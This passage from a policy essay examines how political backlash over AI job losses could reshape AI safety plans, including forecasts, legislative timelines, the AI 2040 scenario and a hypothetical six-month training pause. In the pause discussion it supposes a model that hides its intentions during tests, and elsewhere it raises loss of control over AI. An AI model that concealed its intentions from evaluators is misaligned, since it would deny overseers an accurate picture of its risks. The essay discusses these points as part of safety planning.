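One percentage point is about 2.76 million people, so roughly 12 million fewer adults would have jobs than at today's rate. Fewer than three million of them would be counted as additional unemployed people. Many of the others would be retired, since the population is aging, and the economists attributed only about half of the fall in participation by 2050 to AI. Still, a politician who waits for Hall's threshold could miss most of the change.

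The economists were very unsure of these numbers. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives a range of 54.7% to 62.3% for labor force participation in 2030 under rapid progress. The low end would be a collapse, and the high end would be hardly any change. In the survey's working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast it would improve. Evidence like METR's is therefore of little help in predicting when the job losses will come.

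Several economists expected a long delay because electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centers take years to build, and businesses need time to integrate new tools. But Forethought argues that slow adoption can end suddenly once a technology is good enough.

The hypothetical insurer could go through both phases. Improving its AI from 80% to 90% accuracy would save few jobs, because a clerk would still have to check every decision, which takes almost as long as making it. Once mistakes became rare enough for the company to check only one claim in 20, most of the checking work would disappear, perhaps within a single budget year. If many insurers bought the same product, they would reach this point at about the same time.

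Politics can also delay the losses. Cameron describes an analysis by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek. In one of its scenarios, regulation and public skepticism limit the spread of AI and keep its effects on employment manageable. Opposition to data centers could therefore postpone a larger backlash over jobs.

### How quickly Washington can act

The new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. With 55 seats in the Senate, they would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Budget bills need only a majority, but President Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats would need about 12 Republican senators and up to 34 House Republicans to override him. The strictest AI bills are therefore unlikely to become law before a new president takes office on January 20, 2029, unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans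 vote against him.

Large government programs have usually taken years to pass and take effect. The stock market crashed in October 1929, Franklin Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935, and the first monthly pensions went out in January 1940. President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act 14 months after taking office, and its main insurance coverage began almost four years later. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

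Amodei wants lawmakers to start with transparency rules and use what they learn to write stricter ones. Transformer calls this dangerously naive if powerful AI is one or two years away. California's SB 53, one of the transparency laws he had in mind, became law almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. If stricter rules took as long again, they would come in the summer of 2028, after both dates Amodei gives for powerful AI.

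Governments can act much faster in an emergency. Congress passed the main pandemic relief law, the CARES Act, on March 27, 2020, two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency and eight days after the first version was introduced in the Senate. It cost about $2.2 trillion and passed the Senate 96 to 0. The Labor Department had reported the first huge jump in unemployment claims only the day before the act became law. Restrictions came even sooner because governors could close businesses under existing emergency powers.

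AI job losses would lack much of what made the fast pandemic response possible. In March 2020 the cause of the job losses was clear, few people blamed the workers or their employers, and no industry stood to gain from delay. AI companies would dispute that AI caused the layoffs and oppose restrictions, and officials have no emergency power over AI development as clear as a governor's power in an epidemic. If the layoffs came suddenly, Congress could probably still provide generous but crude compensation within weeks, as it did in 2020. The CARES Act added the same $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, largely because many states' old computers could not calculate a share of each person's wage, so many people received more than they had earned at work. Congress would find it much harder to write good rules for frontier developers.

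### Three possible dates

Suppose that "large job losses" means Hall's two-point rise in unemployment. The table compares three dates at which transformative AI might arrive.

| Arrival | National elections after 2026 | What the law could contain by then | Large job losses by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | None | State laws already signed, and federal measures that Trump accepts | Unlikely without a recession |
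| End of 2029 | President and Congress in 2028 | Also emergency aid and new taxes; perhaps a safety law, but hardly a working agency | About as likely as not |
| End of 2033 | Also Congress in 2030, and president and Congress in 2032 | Also large programs and established agencies | Very likely |

The assumption that politics stays fixed is most plausible if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027. California's law on AI layoffs would have been in force for six months, and Congress might have required better data on job losses. Magma, Karnofsky's imaginary company, would be dealing with today's president.

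Even so, politics might change before Magma's plan is finished. If Magma used more than about 13 of the 24 months it might be able to wait, a new president would take office before the delay ended. The 2028 candidates would be campaigning throughout the delay, and some would probably campaign on whether to extend it. So even if a planner can assume that politics stays the same until transformative AI arrives, that assumption doesn't hold for a two-year pause afterward.

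By the **end of 2029**, the new president would have been in office for 11 months. That is long enough to pass aid and tax laws. Obama signed a large stimulus law four weeks after taking office, and Trump signed his first tax law in December of his first year. Eleven months is probably too short to set up an agency that can inspect frontier models, unless the previous Congress had already created it.

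The estimate for job losses is based on the economists' survey. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, progress will have been at least roughly as fast as in the survey's rapid scenario, for which the economists expected 6% unemployment in 2030. The losses would have to show by early 2028 to affect which candidates win the primaries, and Goldman Sachs expects little before then. Losses in the summer of 2028 could still decide the general election. Hall guesses in Free Systems that a rise in unemployment of five or six points, as in the recession after 2008, would wipe out the Republican Party in 2028. Voters would then be choosing a president because of AI unemployment, but the candidates would have written most of their programs before it happened.

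If transformative AI arrives at the **end of 2033**, Congress would have had time to correct a bad AI law or repeal a good one. A recession would probably have tested Goldman's theory that automation shows up in downturns, because the current expansion, which began in 2020, would otherwise have to last three years longer than any on record. It would make little sense to plan around the politics of 2026.

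When transformative AI arrives depends partly on what politicians do. The AI Futures forecast of 2027 assumes no large deliberate slowdown, so a law ordering one could allow later elections to affect policy before transformative AI arrives.

### If AI automates AI research first

AI could transform AI research while most offices still look much as they do now. AI companies can use their own models without asking a client or an insurance regulator, and their staff know how to correct the models' mistakes. Much of their work is code, which a computer can test. They also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies also run their models with vastly more computing power than ordinary customers can.

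METR's findings are consistent with this. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's researchers already work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, while national statistics still show no clear effect on employment. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that its Claude models will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The figures are Anthropic's own and the trend may change, but Todd's dates fall before Goldman Sachs expects larger job losses.

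Laying off every researcher at the leading AI companies would hardly affect the unemployment rate, so politicians watching that rate would have no warning and would have to rely on what the developers disclose. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold in its safety policy for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

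Even after an intelligence explosion, it would take time to replace every office worker. Companies would still have to buy the new systems, and robots and power plants would take time to build. Voters could therefore have months or years to respond to the job losses that followed. But that response would come too late to influence how developers tested the first of these systems, or whether the developers kept control of them.

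### Fear can move politics first

The obvious reply is that voters and politicians act before layoffs happen. Planners who assumed that politics would stay as it was in 2022 would already have been wrong by the end of 2026. By then, with unemployment near 4%, states had passed laws about AI layoffs, voters had rejected data centers in dozens of places, and a senator had proposed banning superintelligence.

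Hall thinks this has limits because American politics is reactive. He argues that in modern times the United States has never adopted a major economic policy before the disruption it was meant to address. The Social Security reform of 1983 is a partial exception, since it raised the retirement age for people who would not retire for decades. But Congress passed it only when the pension fund was months from running out of money.

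The record so far supports Hall on jobs. Fear of job losses has led mostly to disclosure laws, and voters have opposed data centers mainly for other reasons. Even popular measures may stall. About 72% of the economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute favored retraining support for workers in jobs at high risk of automation, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

Fear of AI may move politicians sooner than job losses do, because AI companies now provide much of the evidence for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to design their own successors could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. If officials act before 2028, warnings like this one, or incidents like those Sanders cited, seem more likely to prompt them than the unemployment figures.

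Congress could also seek such evidence directly. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give members the material the company removed from METR's assessment. A subpoena does not need the president's signature or 60 votes in the Senate, so a committee could issue one within weeks of the new Congress's first meeting. Anthropic might contest the subpoena in court. The company says the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers, but a committee could address that concern by reading the evidence in private.

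## What published safety plans leave out

Researchers and companies that publish plans for developing advanced AI safely usually discuss politics, but few consider how a fight over jobs could change the governments and companies their plans rely on. When they mention job losses, they usually treat them as a problem to solve after the decisions that matter most for safety.

### What planners assume about politics

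Karnofsky's *AI Strategy Nearcasting* assumes a world like today's, as do his later nearcasts. In one of them, AI systems come to manage companies' finances, write their business plans and help politicians draft laws. After a series of alarming incidents, many people call for an immediate halt, but companies carry on because they fear that a rival or another country will overtake them. Elections and job losses play no part in the story, although AI does much of the economy's work by then. Karnofsky wanted to show what might happen if people paid little attention to the danger, so he partly assumed that the public would be weak.

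*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, gives the public a slightly larger role. In the scenario, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By October 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Only 3% did so in an actual Reuters/Ipsos poll before the 2026 midterms, so that share would have to grow almost sevenfold in a year to match the scenario. Even with that much public concern, a small committee of officials and company leaders decides in the scenario whether the leading developer slows down.

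Google DeepMind's technical approach to safety, also published in April 2025, lists the assumptions it rests on. These are about technology, such as that developers will keep using today's general methods and that AI will not stop improving at the human level. Engineers can reasonably leave politics to others, but somebody still has to ask whether a company will have the money and permission to carry out such a plan.

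Dario Amodei published two essays called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September and November 2026. In the second, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can do this without asking Congress or voters, but it needs investors who will tolerate the delay, and they would probably be less patient if new taxes or bans had already reduced its income. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not belong to any one lab or interest group. Voters could then choose a pace to protect their jobs, even if safety researchers disagreed with it.

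Some planners allow for changes in politics. In October 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans by how much political will they would need, from an international agreement to slow AI development for years to the efforts of a few worried employees at a company that does not take the danger seriously. This lets people prepare for several levels of support, but it leaves out which policies people support. Anger about job losses could create strong support for keeping AI out of offices and none for inspecting frontier models.

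*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends starting now to build the ability to halt frontier AI, so that governments can use it if enough political will develops. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while learning to regulate competently in case they need to. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* comes closest to treating jobs as a political variable, with five scenarios that differ in how many workers AI displaces and whether the public trusts it.

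### The politics of Plan A

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes, as a recommendation rather than a forecast, how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the scenario year by year. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown, which China accepts. The two countries track down nearly all the world's AI chips and check each other's data centers. In 2035 they pause at AI that matches the best human experts in every field, then spend the next five years learning how to make stronger AI safe.

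The authors' most generous assumption is that the government would do what they recommended, as Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, explained in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, adds that other countries still have to behave realistically. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo, report that the authors see a 5% to 20% chance of Plan A or something like it. A later version that Hamamoto describes gives 3% to 15%, compared with 25% to 50% for a race at nearly full speed.

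Politics does change in this scenario. The 2028 candidates argue over five options, ranging from a full race to a complete shutdown. The scenario leaves open who wins and assumes only that the winner carries out their campaign policy, which real presidents often fail to do.

Job losses, however, come mostly after the agreement. Kokotajlo ranks jobs fourth among the problems he wants to solve, behind loss of control over AI, concentration of power and a third world war, and ahead of terrorists with biological weapons. In the version that Hamamoto describes, the share of adults with jobs falls from about 60% today to 52% in 2033 and 17% in 2038. A "citizen's dividend" for each adult starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, so Americans start receiving the money before most of them lose their jobs.

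The order could easily be different. If large job losses came in the first half of 2028, with no dividend expected soon, the candidates would be arguing about layoffs and benefits in the same months when the plan calls for them to choose a policy on superintelligence.

A reader who commented on the announcement noticed two other gaps. The plan assumes that politicians will come to see AI as a race that only a deal with China can stop, though most politicians now treat AI and China as separate subjects. It also doesn't consider that the government might take over the AI companies. The reader argued that in a campaign where candidates compete to sound toughest on unpopular companies, promising a takeover would beat any milder proposal. Mass layoffs would make that promise even more attractive.

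The plan also depends on voters supporting the dividend and other large reforms in the 2030s. Alexander explains that the authors expect trustworthy AI forecasters to build this support by showing voters and politicians what each policy would lead to. But few Americans trust information from AI most of the time, and people who lost their jobs to AI might trust its political advice even less.

The dividend still improves on plans that ignore jobs. Buteau points out in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* that the dividend also helps sustain the agreement, because the public would turn against a deal that left it with the disruption while a few companies kept the gains.

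Kokotajlo now regrets the order of these steps, and told Lawfare that serious American regulation should probably come before the deal with China, since many Americans want regulation whatever China does. *How to pace the US frontier*, the August proposals from his team at the AI Futures Project, starts with American regulation and allows for a government that planners may not like. A rule on how companies divide their computing power would treat every frontier developer alike. A rule based on experts' risk estimates could be better for safety, but officials could use it to punish a company they disliked.

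### What pressure over jobs could change

Voters angry about job losses could change at least six things that safety planners usually take as given, and each change could help or harm safety.

| What could change | How the change could help safety | How it could harm safety |
|---|---|---|
| Time before dangerous systems | A moratorium delays all American developers | A ban on using AI in offices leaves developers with spare chips for research |
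| Growth in computing power | Local bans on data centers delay the largest training runs | Companies build in countries where American inspectors have no access |
| Who holds office | New leaders owe the industry nothing and order independent tests | Officials who understand frontier models lose their posts |
| Officials' attention | Hearings on jobs give legislators a chance to ask about dangerous models | Layoffs take up all the time that Congress has for AI |
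| Developers' revenue | Companies can afford fewer chips | Companies cut safety research or release models early to raise money |
| Willingness to fund or accept safety measures | Voters who distrust the companies demand outside inspection | Companies already facing bans and taxes fight every further rule |

Some evidence suggests that attention to jobs can help. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes a campaign stop by Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan who had just announced a plan to make companies pay for retraining workers who lose jobs to AI. A faith leader told her that AI felt like an existential threat, and she answered with proposals on both job losses and safety. This one case shows that a candidate can campaign on both issues, but not that a legislature with a crowded calendar would take up both.

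Time, computing power and revenue affect one another, so two restrictions can partly cancel each other out. Suppose a developer's computing power would normally double in a year, but temporary bans stopped the 45% of planned US data-center capacity that Goldman Sachs thought they might affect. The developer's computing power would then grow by 55% in a year and take about 19 months to double. That seven-month delay is much longer than the taxes now before Congress would cause.

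But the developer can change how it uses its chips. Hamamoto reports that in September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee, citing outside estimates, that the leading labs use around half of their computing power for AI research. If this developer raised the share from 50% to 65%, it would have as much for research after a year as it would have had without the bans:

0.65 × 1.55 ≈ 0.50 × 2.00

The developer's customers would get only a little over half as much as they otherwise would, and the lost sales would normally make this choice expensive. But if Congress had also banned AI from many offices, the developer would have fewer sales to lose. Voters could therefore win both restrictions without delaying dangerous systems.

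### A six-month slowdown under three governments

Suppose again that Karnofsky's Magma has a model that can hide its intentions during tests, and that its leaders want the government to stop all American frontier training for six months while researchers study the problem.

AI Futures Project describes a simple kind of pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Inspectors could check compliance more easily than they could judge which research is dangerous. The team thinks the government could order such a pause today with almost no preparation.

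If **politics stays as it was in 2026**, the decision belongs mostly to the White House. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models, using unspecified criteria. The president can therefore act quickly and without a new law. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so Magma would need him to do more than block releases. He has resisted a general slowdown because he fears China would gain.

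Magma could reply that an American pause would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and might steal American methods. If the president accepted this, the pause could begin within days, but it could end just as quickly because nobody else would have agreed to it.

In the second case, voters in 2028 elect **a restrictive majority** that has promised to protect office jobs. This majority need not be Democratic. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found only two possible Democratic candidates, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who had expressed any support for a pause on data centers. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson worried that Vice President JD Vance might take up the idea before other Democrats did.

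Such a government would gladly slow AI companies down, but Magma's pause would cause more of the job losses its voters had voted against. If developers moved the half of their computing power that they use for research to serving customers, the supply of AI for sale would roughly double. Prices would fall, and the hypothetical insurer could replace its claims clerks more cheaply. Kokotajlo favors this direction, and told Rodriguez and Cox that it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. That order may be safer, but a government elected by office workers would find it very hard to defend to them.

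The new majority would be more likely to leave research alone and instead ban AI from some kinds of office work. To get a pause that such a majority could defend, Magma would have to propose that the freed computing power go to safety research or sit idle. Its rivals would resist this more than the AI Futures version, because they would lose the extra sales that version allows.

The pause might also be hard to end. A government that had won an election by campaigning on jobs would have little reason to let training resume after six months. If Magma's leaders foresaw this, they might withhold their alarming test results.

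In the third case, **a settlement**, Congress gives displaced workers generous benefits and leaves developers free to build what they like. Unions get most of what they asked for, and few politicians want to reopen the subject. Critics already suspect companies of wanting this. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some called OpenAI's proposals for a new social contract a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

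Whether Magma gets its pause would then depend partly on how Congress pays for the benefits. A tax on AI sales would keep raising money during a pause in training, because the companies would still be serving customers. If the benefits came from a public fund that owned shares in the companies, citizens would have a reason to oppose the pause. The details of the settlement therefore matter to Magma years before it needs the six months. The best time to add a power to pause training is while Congress is still writing the settlement, when the companies want something in return.

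### Preparing without knowing the direction

A skeptical planner could accept all this and still see no reason to change anything. If pressure over jobs might make a slowdown easier or harder, and nobody knows which, the two possibilities seem to cancel out.

That would be true only if every plan gained as much from a favorable change as it lost from an unfavorable one. Suppose one group puts all its effort into private talks with the present White House. It has a 60% chance of getting a six-month pause if politics stays the same, but an average chance of only 15% if politics changes. A second group divides its effort among both parties, the unions and the civil servants who would write the order. Its chances are 45% and 35%. If p is the probability that politics stays the same, the first group has the better plan when

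0.60p + 0.15(1 − p) > 0.45p + 0.35(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 57%. The figures are invented, but they show that a planner can choose between the two without knowing whether anger about jobs would help or harm safety on the whole. It is enough to know how likely a change is and how badly each plan would cope with one. Somebody who expects transformative AI at the end of 2027 might reasonably choose the private talks. For somebody who expects it in 2033, they would be a poor bet.

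The objection is sound against attempts to steer the anger itself. Sterri and Skjelbred plan to let the anger grow and Leicht plans to keep the public calm, but both plans depend on knowing which way the anger would push policy. A planner who doesn't know that has no good reason to spend money on increasing or reducing it.

Other preparations are useful in all three of Magma's cases. Inspectors who understand frontier models take time to train, and lawyers can draft several versions of a pause order before anyone needs one. Planners should still test such ideas in detail. Marsh warns in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some policies look great at first but fail once somebody traces their effects through a scenario. Planners could run that test with three different governments instead of one.

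### Measuring job losses and agreeing in advance

Andy Hall designed his proposals to address job losses, but safety planners can use them too. In Free Systems, he argues that his two-point threshold for a backlash is useful only if somebody can measure the rise in unemployment and work out how much of it AI caused. Nobody can currently do this precisely.

Hall wants AI companies to supply part of the missing data, since they can see which tasks customers give to their models. Anthropic has combined estimates of what AI could do in each occupation with records of how people use Claude. OpenAI published a study with the economist David Deming on how people use ChatGPT. Hall doubts that company data can be enough, and he also wants the government to measure job losses better.

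Hall wants AI companies to promise to share profits and compensate displaced workers. These promises would take effect automatically, but only if measured unemployment reached an agreed level. The idea draws on work by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argued that institutions built in calm periods can bind people in turbulent ones.

Hall also wants economists to work out better policies before a crisis, because politicians in a hurry use whatever is available. He thinks the most readily available ideas are bad ones, such as data-center moratoriums, bans on AI in whole industries and taxes on computing power regardless of its use.

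The unemployment rate is a weak trigger because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. It could stay just below a two-point trigger even if AI progressed rapidly. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a slower scenario with the same problem, in which contract work, underemployment and unstable incomes spread while the unemployment rate stays low.

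A better trigger would also measure the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which retirement hardly affects, and would track people in their early twenties separately. It would have to take effect whatever caused the job losses. Companies would object to paying for an ordinary recession, but requiring proof of AI's role would lead to the same disputes as Ron Wyden's Transition Wages.

Any measure of employment would be the wrong trigger for a slowdown, because AI could take over AI research while most people still had jobs. Congress could instead pass a law that pauses training once AI does a set share of a developer's research, or once a model fails a specified safety test. In the longer run, Hall wants an automated auditing system that combines government and lab data to report what is happening inside the companies. Such a system could show when either trigger had been reached,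 if the public trusted whoever ran it.

### When to revise a plan

A planner who assumes that today's politics will continue can decide in advance what evidence would show that the assumption no longer holds. The thresholds below are rough judgments.

| Indicator | In 2026 | Change that should prompt a revision | What to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults with a job | About 60% | A fall of two points within a year | Expect jobs to dominate the next election |
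| Hiring of beginners at companies that use AI heavily | Probably weaker in software and customer service | The gap widens even after interest rates fall | Expect losses to continue without a recession |
| Voters who call AI the country's most important problem | 3% or fewer | 10% | Prepare for laws that Congress writes quickly and in public |
| Possible presidential candidates who support a data-center pause | Two, both Democrats | A front-runner in either party | Draft a slowdown that does not increase AI sales |
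| Share of developers' computing power used for research | Around half | A sharp rise after new limits on AI sales or use | Assume less time before dangerous systems |

The presidential candidates may give the earliest useful warning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, an enormous change from the midterms. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more modest. It argues that every candidate will sound cautious about AI by the general election, so voters' real choice will come in the primaries. AI probably won't be one of voters' top one or two concerns by then, but their concerns are so scattered that it could rank as high as immigration without a huge shift. That would be enough to affect what candidates say and whom they hire.

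The advisers whom candidates hire deserve particular attention because the parties' programs reveal so little. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported in August that Democrats had offered separate proposals, mostly from the left of the party, with little support from other members. A candidate without a program will depend heavily on advisers. If the first advisers come from unions and consumer groups, a planner should expect rules on how employers use AI. The planner should explain the case for a pause in AI training to those advisers during 2027, before the candidate promises something incompatible with it.
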